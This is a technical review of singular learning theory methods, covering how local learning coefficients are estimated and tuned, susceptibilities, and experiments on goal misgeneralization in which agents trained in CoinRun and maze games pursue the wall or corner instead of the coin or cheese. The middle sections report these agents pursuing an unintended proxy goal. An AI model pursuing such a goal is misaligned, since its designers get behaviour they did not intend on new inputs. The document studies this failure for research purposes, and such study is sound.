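### Why the rise in loss gives λ

If the volume V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, its density at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Sampling weights this density by exp(−nβε), so the mean of ε is λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. If the multiplicity m is above 1, the result is slightly lower, about λ − (m−1)/log(nβ).

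The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. At this β, the average of nLₙ(w) matches the two leading terms of the free energy, nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n. Subtracting nLₙ(w\*) and dividing by log n gives λ with a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)). For λ = 100 and n = 1,000,000, this error is about 2.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. It starts at w\* and repeats the step

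Δw = (η/2) · [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + noise,

where η is the step size, the gradient comes from a random batch of examples, and the noise in each parameter is normal with variance η. A step costs about as much as a training step. The average of the batch losses along the chain, leaving out its first part, serves as E[Lₙ(w)].

### Choosing the inputs and the reference function

A test of how λ changes as the inputs widen should use a wider set that includes the training inputs as well as new ones, because λ is guaranteed not to fall only if the wider support contains the original one. Mixing in new inputs also makes each training input less frequent, which can lower the estimate of λ but not its exact value. Raising nβ in proportion corrects for this. For example, doubling nβ for a half-and-half mixture gives every training input the same weight in the exponent as before. With a quadratic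 loss and a perfect sampler, the estimate then cannot fall either.

On new inputs, the network's own outputs are a safer reference than outside labels. The loss then measures how far the outputs at w differ from those at w\*. It is never negative and is zero at w\*, so w\* is a minimum on any inputs. With outside labels, w\* may not be a minimum on the new inputs. The sampler can then drift to parameters with a lower loss, which makes the estimate negative.

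The coin example shows how large the error can be. We assume that the features take the values 1 and −1 and that training ended at the wall setting (0,1). We estimate this setting's coefficient from n = 10,000 inputs, which makes nβ about 1,086. Of these inputs, 90% are (1,1) and 10% are the separating input (1,−1). With γ = 1, a perfect sampler and the setting's own scores as the reference, the estimate is 1.00, which matches the exact λ. If we use the intended labels as the reference instead, the estimate is −216, because the sampler moves to the coin setting, where the loss is lower by 0.2. Multiplied by nβ, that difference contributes −217 to the estimate.

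A positive estimate can have the same problem. In a direction where the loss at w\* has slope g and curvature c, the slope lowers the estimate by at least (nβg)²/(2(nβc + γ)). A large network has many directions that add to the estimate, so a reported 80 could be 100 from those directions minus 20 from slopes.

Lau and colleagues warn that estimates can be negative even at a local minimum if the chain moves to a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a stronger pull towards w\*, though with the first two the chain may explore too little. If the network's own outputs are the reference, no region has a lower loss than w\*, so a negative estimate can only come from a programming error.

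Using the network's own outputs as labels also removes label noise, and with it the random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)). The gradient at w\* is zero for every example, so random batches add little noise near it. The reference function is realizable, which suits the theory. Lau and colleagues generated labels this way in their tests on deep linear networks.

The resulting coefficient cannot show whether the network's outputs on the new inputs are correct.

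For a language model, we can keep the chosen texts and replace only the target for each next token with the model's own predicted probabilities. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) instead let the model generate whole texts for a related measure of curvature. This makes w\* optimal but changes the inputs as well as the targets.

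### Setting the sampler

For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature c contributes

½ · nβc/(nβc + γ)

to the estimate. A strong pull therefore hides directions that the data constrain only weakly. In the coin example, with the setting's own scores as the reference, the estimate falls from 1.00 at γ = 1 to 0.82 at γ = 100 and 0.42 at γ = 1,000. Strengthening the pull does not rescue the estimate with the intended labels either, which is still −70 at γ = 1,000.

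If the pull is too weak, the sampler can reach points with a different LLC. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, a chain that starts at (0,1), where the LLC is ½, can move to the other axis, where it is ¼. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on γ.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size η the most important setting. In the coin example, chains diverge if η is above about 0.002. At half that value they stay stable, but the estimate is 1.50 instead of 1.00. At η = 0.0001 the estimate is 1.03.

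We don't know the true coefficient of a real network, so we need another way to detect steps that are too large. Some exact samplers correct numerical errors by accepting or rejecting each proposed step with a calculated probability. Lau and colleagues compute this acceptance probability without rejecting any steps, and recommend tuning η until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means that the steps are too large. (Their text accidentally reverses which way to adjust η.) Computing the probability at one step in twenty is enough.

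Small steps require long chains, especially if some inputs are rare. Suppose the separating input makes up 0.1% of the inputs, with γ = 1 and η = 0.0001. The variance in the direction that this input constrains reaches 27% of its final value after 1,000 steps and 96% after 10,000. A chain that is too short therefore underestimates λ, and the error can be larger on the wider set of inputs than on the training inputs. Lau and colleagues advise running each chain until its loss is flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. In their experiments, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

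When comparing two sets of inputs, it is best to use the same step size and chain length for both, chosen so that these checks pass on each set.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Deep linear networks are the main test case because their exact coefficients can be calculated. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the exact values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, those exact values were global coefficients, and the global coefficient is only a lower bound on the local learning coefficient (LLC) at the parameters they sampled around.

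Hitchcock and Hoogland improved on this by generating parameter settings whose exact LLC they could compute. Their "special" settings are the most degenerate, with the lowest LLC of all the true parameters, while the "generic" settings are less degenerate on average. Calculating the exact LLC of a generic setting takes a lot of compute, so they used generic settings only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters.

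They compared five samplers, using a million examples and 50,000 steps per chain. Each sampler had some step size at which its average relative error was close to zero, but for SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and, in the larger networks, also ranked pairs of coefficients correctly over a wider range.

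Hitchcock and Hoogland consider RMSPropSGLD the easiest to tune because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, which is harder to notice. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated coefficients for parts of a small language model, where no exact values exist. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent results across step sizes, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values.

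The remaining biases could distort comparisons between input ranges. In the small networks, SGLD underestimated the LLC at special settings but was accurate at generic ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic settings, but only slightly, if at all, at special ones. Narrow inputs also make a setting more degenerate, so if the same biases occur there, both kinds of sampler would exaggerate the rise in λ when the inputs widen. The benchmark does not test this because it never compares two input distributions for the same network.

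The reduced-rank regression example could be used to test the sampler. With a target of rank 1, λ is 3.5 on the whole space and 2.5 on a plane where the target keeps that rank. A sampler that cannot reproduce this difference of 1 is unlikely to be reliable for comparisons in a larger network. At n = 1,000,000, even a perfect sampler would return about 3.4 instead of 3.5 when the multiplicity is 2.

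Success on linear networks may not carry over to others. In a deep linear network, the LLC is always half the number of directions that lead off the set of true parameters, but in general half that number is only an upper bound. The benchmark contains no degeneracy like that of K = w₁²w₂⁴ near (1,0), where one direction leads off the set but the LLC is ¼ instead of ½.

There is also no proof that the samplers should work. The known convergence theorems for SGLD require a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this requirement for two or more layers. They regard explaining the good results near w\* as an open theoretical problem.

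### The same attention heads on text and code

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator to a trained language model and changed the text while keeping the model's weights fixed. They call the result a data-refined LLC. Their model was a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. It was trained on part of the Pile to predict the next token. To study one head at a time, they let the sampler move only that head's weights.

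On the training text, estimates for the heads in the second layer roughly matched how much each head had to store. Heads that followed a simple rule, including two induction heads, had low estimates. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B the next time A appears. Heads that had memorised many common token sequences, called multigrams, had higher estimates.

Wang and colleagues then computed the estimates on code from GitHub. They expected lower values for heads specialised in multigrams that are uncommon in code, and higher values for the induction heads, because code repeats names and syntax. The results confirmed both predictions. At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical estimates on the training text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher estimate than 1:7 on code. The paper plots these differences over the course of training.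 Wang and colleagues are more confident about the order of two heads than about the size of the gap between them.

A separate test supports the order. Wang and colleagues replaced each induction head's output with its average and looked for the tokens whose predictions worsened most. These tokens involved more punctuation and special characters for head 1:6 than for head 1:7. The trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, a simpler measure of curvature, was too noisy on code to be conclusive.

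Wang and colleagues also estimated the coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns that such a model can learn. Early in training, these estimates resembled those on the Pile. Later they fell relative to the Pile estimates for all heads, including first-layer heads that still seemed to deal mainly with multigrams. The researchers therefore suspected that those first-layer heads had begun to help second-layer heads predict more complex patterns. Tests that blocked the connection between the layers supported this idea for nested brackets.

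These results are good evidence that heads specialise, but they are hard to interpret as exact values of λ. The loss on code used the actual next tokens as labels. The definition of the data-refined LLC assumes that the head's weights are at a local minimum of the new loss, but training on a broad mixture of text does not guarantee that they are at a local minimum of the loss on code alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in general to establish that w\* is a minimum.

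The estimates for induction heads are higher on code, which Wang and colleagues treat as part of the training distribution. But with the network's own outputs as the reference, restricting the inputs to a part of their support cannot raise the exact coefficient. The estimates probably rise because code contains more induction patterns, so the loss on code constrains the induction heads more tightly. For example, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.01 on general text and 0.1 on code contributes 0.05 to the estimate on general text and 0.25 to the estimate on code, although it adds ½ to the exact λ in both cases.

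The comparison therefore shows which heads matter more for one kind of familiar text than for another, but it does not cover inputs that never occurred in training. To cover those, one would have to add some, such as the separating inputs in the coin example, and use the network's own outputs on them as the reference.

### Responses to a small change in the data

A separate sampling run for every set of inputs is expensive. Susceptibilities offer a cheaper alternative for small changes. Mix a small fraction δ of a new distribution q′ into the original one, so that the loss changes from L to L + δ(L′ − L), where L′ is the loss on q′. The average of any quantity φ(w) over the sampled settings then changes at the rate

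−nβ · Cov(φ, L′ − L)

at δ = 0. This rate is the susceptibility of φ to q′. The covariance uses samples from the original distribution, so one chain is enough for many choices of q′. Baker, Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to interpret small language models in *Structural inference* (2025).

The new distribution can be as narrow as a single token in its context. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes how to average the susceptibilities of single tokens over a category such as word beginnings, spacing or induction patterns. The average approximates the response to one of the modes that Chen and Murfet define. This is useful because the modes of real text are not known in advance.

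Wang and Murfet arrange susceptibilities in a matrix with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each possible change to the data. Multiplying the matrix by a list of small data changes gives the predicted change in every quantity. Patterning reverses the calculation by starting from a desired change in the network and solving for the data that should produce it. Their bracket-matching experiment used this approach with the LLC as the measured quantity.

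Because the prediction is linear, it can fail at very small values of δ for inputs that training excluded. Suppose training in the coin example used only (1,1), and let t be the change in the score for (1,−1) relative to w\*. With γ = 1, the average of t² over the samples is 2. At nβ = 1,086, the susceptibility of this average to adding (1,−1), with the setting's own scores as the reference, is about −4,300. For δ = 0.001, the linear prediction is therefore that the average falls by 4.3, which would make it negative, whereas the correct average is 0.63.

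This susceptibility equals −4nβ/γ², so doubling γ divides it by four. The training data do not constrain t, so only the pull towards w\* keeps t small. A large susceptibility to an excluded input can therefore reflect the analyst's choice of γ as much as anything the network learned.

In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) used the method to compute susceptibilities for 38,019 finite automata, simple machines that read a string and accept or reject it. All of the automata correctly classify a finite set of test strings by whether each contains an A or a 0, but their susceptibilities can still distinguish them. Automata in which accepted and rejected strings pass through entirely separate intermediate states form one large cluster. Snikkers and colleagues also prove that such separation produces blocks of low rank in the susceptibility matrix. But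 the separation describes how an automaton reaches its answers, so the clusters alone do not show what it would answer on an untested string.

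## Testing which goal an agent learns when training cannot tell two goals apart

The example of the coin and the wall comes from an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent must get past enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reward of 10 for the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin away from the wall, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and often missed the coin.

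They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. The larger the share of such levels, the less often the agents missed the coin in testing. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that a share of 2% was enough to prevent the problem in this game, and that this was the smallest nonzero share in the original experiment.

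The coin doesn't have to move far during training for agents to learn to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agents went for the coin wherever it was. This fits the earlier calculation with graded features, in which any variation in the coin's distance from the wall made the coin setting the only true parameter.

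### Cheese in the corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a test in which the share of separating inputs is easy to control. A mouse moves through a maze on a 13 × 13 grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner require the same moves. In a share α of the levels, the cheese is in a random place. Nearly all of these levels separate the two goals, except those where the cheese lands in the corner or behind walls.

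The researchers tested the trained agents on levels with randomly placed cheese. Agents given ordinary training, which draws its levels from a fixed distribution, did badly on this test until α reached about 10%. These agents could still find their way through a maze. They did well when the cheese was in the corner, but they also went to the corner when it was elsewhere.

If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average return of an agent that always goes to the corner is at most α below the best possible. When α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can end with a corner-seeking agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is possible, but they do not model inductive bias, so their theorem does not establish how often it happens.

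Training includes too many separating levels for a shortage of them to explain the failures. A run of 200 million steps draws 256 new levels every 32,768 steps, or about 1.6 million in total. At α = 1%, the cheese is away from the corner in about 16,000 of these. In the coin example, a Bayesian learner needs only about 100 examples at that share before the separating input starts to matter. One likely reason for the difference is that the coin model receives the correct score for every input, whereas the mouse gets a reward from displaced cheese only if it reaches it, which seldom happens once the mouse reliably heads for the corner.

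Longer training helped only a little in a second maze, where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the unintended goal is to reach the dish. Ordinary training worked when α was at least 1%. At 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained past the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, the gains from further training diminished, even at 1.5 billion steps.

In the dish maze, the encoding of the inputs also affects which goal the network learns. In the main experiments, the network received six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α. The coin example shows the same effect if the model has six copies of the wall feature, each with its own weight. Gradient descent from zero then raises all seven weights equally to 1/7, so the wall gets a total weight of 6/7 in the final score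 and the coin gets 1/7. The learning coefficient is ½ with either one copy or six, because the training inputs still constrain only the sum of the weights.

### Training on levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods based on regret. Regret is the amount by which an agent's expected return falls short of the best possible return on the same level. A corner-seeking agent has high regret on most levels with displaced cheese. The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, which raises the share of separating levels in training. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents at α = 1%, and some did so at lower values of α.

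In the realizable case, this kind of reweighting leaves the exact λ unchanged as long as α is above zero, but it can greatly change what an agent learns in a limited number of steps.

At α = 0, every stored level has its cheese in the corner, so reweighting cannot favor levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The ACCEL method also makes random edits to stored levels. When the researchers allowed edits that move the cheese, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0. These edits add new inputs to the support.

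The methods depend on good estimates of regret. In a third maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts, but it did well when given the exact value.

The researchers also tried placing the displaced cheese only in a small region around the corner. Some regret-based agents then learned to find cheese anywhere, but ordinary training failed at every region size. Ordinary training succeeded with a similarly restricted range in Shah and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, but every level in that experiment drew its coin's position from the wider range, while only a share α of the maze levels drew their cheese's position that way.

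### Learning coefficients for regret

These experiments record behaviour and do not estimate λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning and estimates LLCs for agents in a simplified cheese maze. It replaces the excess loss K(w) with the regret G(w) of a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A region's posterior weight before normalisation is then the integral over that region of the prior times exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ estimates the regret from n recorded episodes.

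Each episode comes from the policy that the agent had at the time, so it does not directly show how a different policy would have done. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with a weighted average. If episode τᵢ came from the policy with parameters wᵢ, then

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ g(τᵢ) · q(τᵢ|w) / q(τᵢ|wᵢ).

Here q(τ|w) is the probability of episode τ under the policy w, and g(τ) is the best expected return from the episode's starting position minus the episode's actual return. The ratio depends only on the two policies' action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel.

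The main theorem requires g(τ) ≥ 0 for every episode that can occur. This holds in a maze where every move has a fixed effect, but it fails in games of chance. For example, if the best available bet pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, its expected return is 1, so an episode that pays 2 has g = −1.

When the condition holds, an optimal policy never produces an episode with g above zero, so its Gₙ is exactly zero on every sample. The free energy formula keeps its form, with Gₙ in place of the loss and λ as the exponent of the volume of parameters with regret below ε. Two goals that are both optimal in training therefore have the same Gₙ, just as two functions that agree on every training input have the same loss, and their free energies can differ only through λ and the smaller terms.

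However, two optimal policies may behave differently even on the training levels. If the cheese is above and to the left of the mouse in an open grid, moving up and moving left are equally good, and any mixture of the two has zero regret. The λ for regret thus measures how precisely the parameters must be set to perform well, which may require less precision than reproducing one particular optimal policy.

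### Three phases of training

Elliott and colleagues used a 13 × 13 grid with walls only around the edge. This leaves 11 × 11 open cells and 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese in different cells. Their mixing parameter α means nearly the same as before. With probability 1 − α the cheese is in the top left corner, and otherwise it is equally likely to be anywhere. The main runs use a discount factor of 0.98, so reaching the cheese after T moves gives a return of 0.98^(T−1), and shorter paths score higher.

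They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more probable the higher the return that follows them. The grid is small enough that they could calculate the exact regret throughout training. The regret fell in steps, with long periods in which the policy hardly changed. For 25 runs at α = 0.6, they estimated the LLC at several points within each of these phases:

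| Phase | Where the mouse goes | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | to the corner, passing through the cheese when a shortest path allows | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | to the cheese by a shortest path | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimate rose sharply at each transition, as the regret fell. In the second half of phase 3, the estimate declined gradually although the policy barely changed, which suggests that the network's way of computing the same behaviour was becoming simpler.

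Phase 2b resembles the unintended goal and phase 3 is the intended one. In the paper's illustrated example, stopping training after 2,000 steps would have produced an agent that goes to the corner. Elliott and colleagues argue that misgeneralization can arise this way, with a simple policy with higher regret persisting until there are enough data to favour a more complex policy with lower regret.

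The LLC estimates come from a sampler that adapts its step size to each parameter, with nβ = 1,000, a pull of strength 200 towards the trained parameters, and five chains of 6,000 steps. Because the LLC and the regret change together, the researchers tested whether they were linearly related in the 23 runs that passed through all three phases. They rejected a linear relationship (p ≈ 0.0001), but a curved one remains possible, so the estimate could still contain the same information as the regret.

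The exact coefficients are less certain than the order of the estimates. The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum, and phase 2b may not be one. If the mouse starts just to the left of the cheese, a small probability of moving right lowers the regret in proportion to that probability. A network that could change its behaviour in that one situation could therefore always improve. Even phase 3 does not quite reach zero regret, because the network's output layer gives every action a positive probability, while an optimal policy never moves away from the cheese. The network also contains ReLU units and max-pooling, so it isn't analytic.

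The timing of the transitions gives mixed support to the theory. A lower discount factor penalizes delays more, and as expected, it made the agents leave phase 1 for phase 2b sooner. Elliott and colleagues also expected a larger α to increase the incentive to leave phase 1. But in the formula they fitted to their runs, raising α by 0.1 delays the move to phase 2b by about 69 training steps.

### Why α = 0 is different

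Elliott and colleagues remark that the optimal policies are the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1. For any such α, every placement of mouse and cheese has positive probability, so a policy has zero regret only if it is optimal from every placement.

An agent with one decision per level shows this in full. In a share 1 − α of the levels the coin is on the right, next to the wall, and in the remaining share α it is on the left. Let a be the probability that the agent goes left when the coin is on the right, and b the probability that it goes right when the coin is on the left. If each mistake costs 1, then

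G = (1 − α)a + αb.

For 0 < α < 1, the regret is zero only at a = b = 0. If a and b are the parameters, the near-optimal settings, those with regret at most ε, form a triangle of area ε²/(2α(1 − α)), so λ = 2. At α = 0, the regret is a, so an agent that always goes to the coin (b = 0) and one that always goes to the wall (b = 1) are both optimal, and λ = 1 for both. Each parameter that must be zero adds 1 to λ, instead of the usual ½, because the regret is proportional to the probability of a mistake, not its square.

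In the grid too, the earlier rule about probabilities implies that the exact coefficient at an optimal policy is the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1. The rule does not cover phases 1 and 2b, where the regret is positive for these α. At α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner, so any policy that takes a shortest path to the corner is optimal, whatever it would do if the cheese were elsewhere. Phases 2b and 3 therefore both have zero regret.

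The widening rule implies that the exact LLC of a cheese-seeking agent is no higher at α = 0 than at α = 0.6. No such rule relates it to the LLC of a corner-seeking agent, so the gap of about 202 between phases 2b and 3 at α = 0.6 cannot be assumed to hold at α = 0.

### The critical sample size

For α above zero, the free energy formula gives a rough idea of how much data it takes to favour the intended goal. Let δG be the extra regret of the simpler policy and δλ the amount by which the better policy's coefficient is higher. The simpler policy has the lower free energy as long as n·δG is less than δλ·log n. The order changes at the critical sample size n\*, where

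n\*/log n\* = δλ/δG.

This equation usually has two solutions, and n\* is the larger one. For example, with δλ = 202 from the estimates above and an assumed regret gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 20,200 and n\* is about 250,000 episodes.

The actual regret gap depends on α. When the mouse and the cheese are placed at random, a phase 2b agent misses the cheese unless it lies above the mouse, to its left, or both. This leaves about 71% of placements in which the agent gets nothing. Averaging the lost return over all placements gives a gap of about 0.62α at a discount factor of 0.98, so the assumed gap of 0.01 corresponds to α ≈ 0.016. If we keep δλ at 202, other values of α give:

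| α | Regret gap | n\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 34,000 |
| 0.016 | 0.01 | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00062 | 5 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.000062 | 58 million |

Above n = 3, the ratio n/log n increases without bound. As α goes to zero, δλ/δG therefore grows without bound, and n\* does too, slightly faster than 1/α because of the logarithm. At α = 0 there is no critical sample size, because regret gives no reason to favour one policy over the other, however much data there is.

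These values are far larger than the earlier threshold of n ≈ 1/α, which is about 60 for α = 0.016. They are larger because that threshold marks only when a rare input begins to affect the posterior, and here the rare levels must also outweigh a large difference in complexity.

These numbers are not predictions for a real training run. At α = 0.6, the formula gives 4,600 episodes, but a single training step in this experiment uses 9,600. After 2,000 steps, or about 19 million episodes, the illustrated run was still in phase 2b. The number of episodes in gradient-based training therefore cannot simply be used as n. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the two are related, and they test only the qualitative prediction that regret falls and complexity rises.

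The calculation also leaves out the lower-order terms of the free energy, which may be large when the coefficients are in the hundreds. Changing the prior can delay or remove a transition. The estimates of λ also depend on the sampler's nβ, which was set to 1,000, and δλ could differ at another value.

### A general and a specialised solution

A similar competition occurs in supervised learning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that receive some examples of a linear function and have to predict its value at a new input. The functions used in training come from a limited set. A transformer can solve the task with ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples while keeping its coefficients small and works for any linear function. It can also, in effect, memorise the training functions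 and use the examples to tell which one applies.

For instance, suppose the training functions are y = x and y = −x, with noise of variance 1, and a prompt contains nine examples at x = 1 with an average y of 3. Ridge regression with a standard normal prior estimates the slope as 27/10 = 2.7. The best specialised predictor estimates it as 1, because its only candidate slopes are 1 and −1. The specialised predictor is more accurate on the training functions.

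With an intermediate number of training functions, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression and later specialised. Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. On their account, the general solution is simpler, but the specialised one has lower training loss. They support this explanation with LLC estimates.

In the grid, the simpler policy was the one that failed when the cheese moved, whereas the simpler solution to the regression task is the one that works on new functions. But the two solutions differ in training performance in both experiments, so neither experiment shows what happens when they perform equally well in training.

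### Has anyone compared two goals that tie?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable comparison of the learning coefficients of two goals that are both optimal in training. Wang and Murfet estimated local learning coefficients for classifiers that follow different bracket rules but fit the training data equally well, but those networks do not pursue goals in an environment.

An appendix to the paper by Elliott and colleagues has the closest measurement for agents. They estimated the LLCs of agents trained at other values of α at α = 0, using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret on these levels, so regret cannot explain a difference between their estimates. The transition between the two phases often still appeared as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope. This suggests that the geometry around the parameters changes when an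 agent switches from one goal to the other, even on levels where both goals are optimal.

The estimates do not show which goal has the lower coefficient. They varied much more than at α = 0.6, both within and between runs, and the paper gives no averages for the two phases. Elliott and colleagues suggest that better sampler settings might reduce the noise.

A proper comparison would need about 95 agents of each kind for a difference of 20 in the mean LLC to equal two standard errors, given the standard deviations found at α = 0.6. It would need more at α = 0, where the spread is wider. To compare results at α = 0 with those at α = 0.6, one should also lower nβ from 1,000 to about 400. Corner levels make up about 40% of the mixture at α = 0.6, so this gives each corner level the same weight in the sampler in both cases.

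The result would test whether λ can explain the original misgeneralization, in which agents trained at α = 0 go to the corner. If it can, corner-seeking agents should have a lower λ than cheese-seeking agents on levels with the cheese in the corner. If their λ were equal or higher, something else would have to explain the misgeneralization, such as the starting weights or how quickly gradient descent learns each policy.

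## Judging what simplicity says about behaviour on new inputs

If that comparison found a lower λ for corner-seeking agents on levels with the cheese in the corner, it would help explain why training produces them. But that λ would be the same whatever the agents did on other levels. Levine lists predicting behaviour on new kinds of input as an open problem. One possible starting point is to measure complexity over every input a system might receive.

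### A bound for any sequence of inputs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound that doesn't require the inputs to come from one distribution. The learner is Bayesian, with a uniform prior over a box of parameter settings. It predicts yes-or-no labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. Its error on a label is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that label, so the unit is bits. For any N inputs, any setting w\* in the box and any tolerance ε,

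learner's total error ≤ C + Nε + total error of w\*,

where both errors are expected values over the random labels. C is the number of bits needed to specify the function of w\* to within the tolerance. To find it, let X be the set of all inputs the learner might meet. Take every parameter setting whose log-probabilities differ from those of w\* by at most ε for both labels on every input in X. If these settings fill a fraction p of the box, then C = −log₂ p.

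The proof multiplies the probabilities that the learner gave to the successive labels. Because the learner follows Bayes' rule, this product equals the average, over the box, of the probability that each setting gives to the full sequence of labels. The settings within the tolerance make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the box, and each gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives it. The product is therefore at least 2^(−C−Nε) times the probability under w\*, and taking minus the logarithm gives the bound. The proof works for any inputs from X, in any order.

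To calculate C for the coin example, we code the features as 1 and −1, let both weights lie between −5 and 5, and let a score of s mean that the label is "yes" with probability 2^s/(1 + 2^s). Changing the score by 0.1 then changes each log-probability by at most 0.1, so we can apply the tolerance to the score. Doing so overestimates C slightly, but the bound still holds.

Take the coin setting (1,0) as w\*. If (1,1) is the only input, the settings within a tolerance of 0.1 are those with w₁ + w₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. They fill an area of 1.8 out of 100, so C is 5.8 bits. If X also contains (1,−1), then w₁ − w₂ has to lie between 0.9 and 1.1 as well. The area shrinks to 0.02 and C rises to 12.3 bits. Smaller tolerances cost more:

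| Tolerance | C on (1,1) alone | C on (1,1) and (1,−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 bits | 12.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 9.1 bits | 18.9 bits |
| 0.001 | 12.4 bits | 25.6 bits |

The wall setting (0,1) has the same scores. So including the separating input makes C refer to one complete function instead of a line of them, but it does not make this learner favour the coin over the wall.

Bushnaq points out that leaving inputs out of X can make the bound tighter. For example, if an image classifier will never receive images above a certain brightness, we can ignore how it would label them. In the coin example, leaving out (1,−1) saves 6.5 bits, but the bound then no longer covers levels where the agent gets the coin away from the wall.

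### Worst case and average

The volume V(ε) used to define λ limits the average error over the training distribution, whereas C limits the largest error on any input in X. The difference matters when a separating input is rare. With the squared loss, an error of 0.1 in every score gives K = 0.005. If (1,−1) makes up one in a thousand inputs, the wall setting's error of 2 on that input adds only 0.002 to K. The wall setting therefore matches the coin setting within an average tolerance of 0.005, but not within a worst-case tolerance of 0.1.

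Bushnaq's bound still applies when the inputs change, unlike λ on the training distribution. Suppose the coin setting is the true rule and the learner sees (1,1) 999,000 times and then (1,−1) 1,000 times. With the best choice of ε, the bound limits the learner's total expected error, beyond what random labels make unavoidable, to about 45 bits. This excess is never negative on any input, so the last 1,000 inputs can contribute at most about 45 bits, or 0.045 bits each on average.

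This guarantee requires the learner to receive the new labels. The first 999,000 inputs show that w₁ + w₂ is close to 1, but leave w₁ − w₂ equally likely to be anywhere between −9 and 9. On the first (1,−1), the learner therefore gives "yes" a probability of ½ instead of the correct ⅔, an excess error of 0.08 bits. If it receives no more labels, it repeats this error on all 1,000 new inputs, for a total of 82 bits. A network whose weights stay fixed after training can't learn from new labels either. Even for a single new input, the guarantee only limits the excess error to 45 bits, which is too loose to be useful.

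### Is there a λ for every input?

Bushnaq asks how C behaves as ε goes to zero. It may grow in proportion to log(1/ε), with a constant that plays the role of λ. If so, Bushnaq would like to know how much larger this constant is than λ on the training distribution, and whether the samplers that estimate λ could estimate it too. (An earlier copy of *From SLT to AIT* has the constant as smaller instead of larger, which Bushnaq has since corrected.)

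For a finite set of inputs, the earlier results give the rate at which C grows as the tolerance shrinks. In the table, each halving of the tolerance adds one bit to C on (1,1) alone and two bits on both inputs. These rates are twice the learning coefficients, ½ and 1, because an error of ε in the score gives a K of order ε². The same reasoning applies to any finite X on which the model is analytic in its parameters and gives neither label probability zero. The largest error and the root of the summed squared errors are then within constant factors of each other, so C grows like 2λ log₂(1/ε). Here λ is the global learning coefficient for a distribution that includes every input in X, with the outputs of w\* as the reference function.

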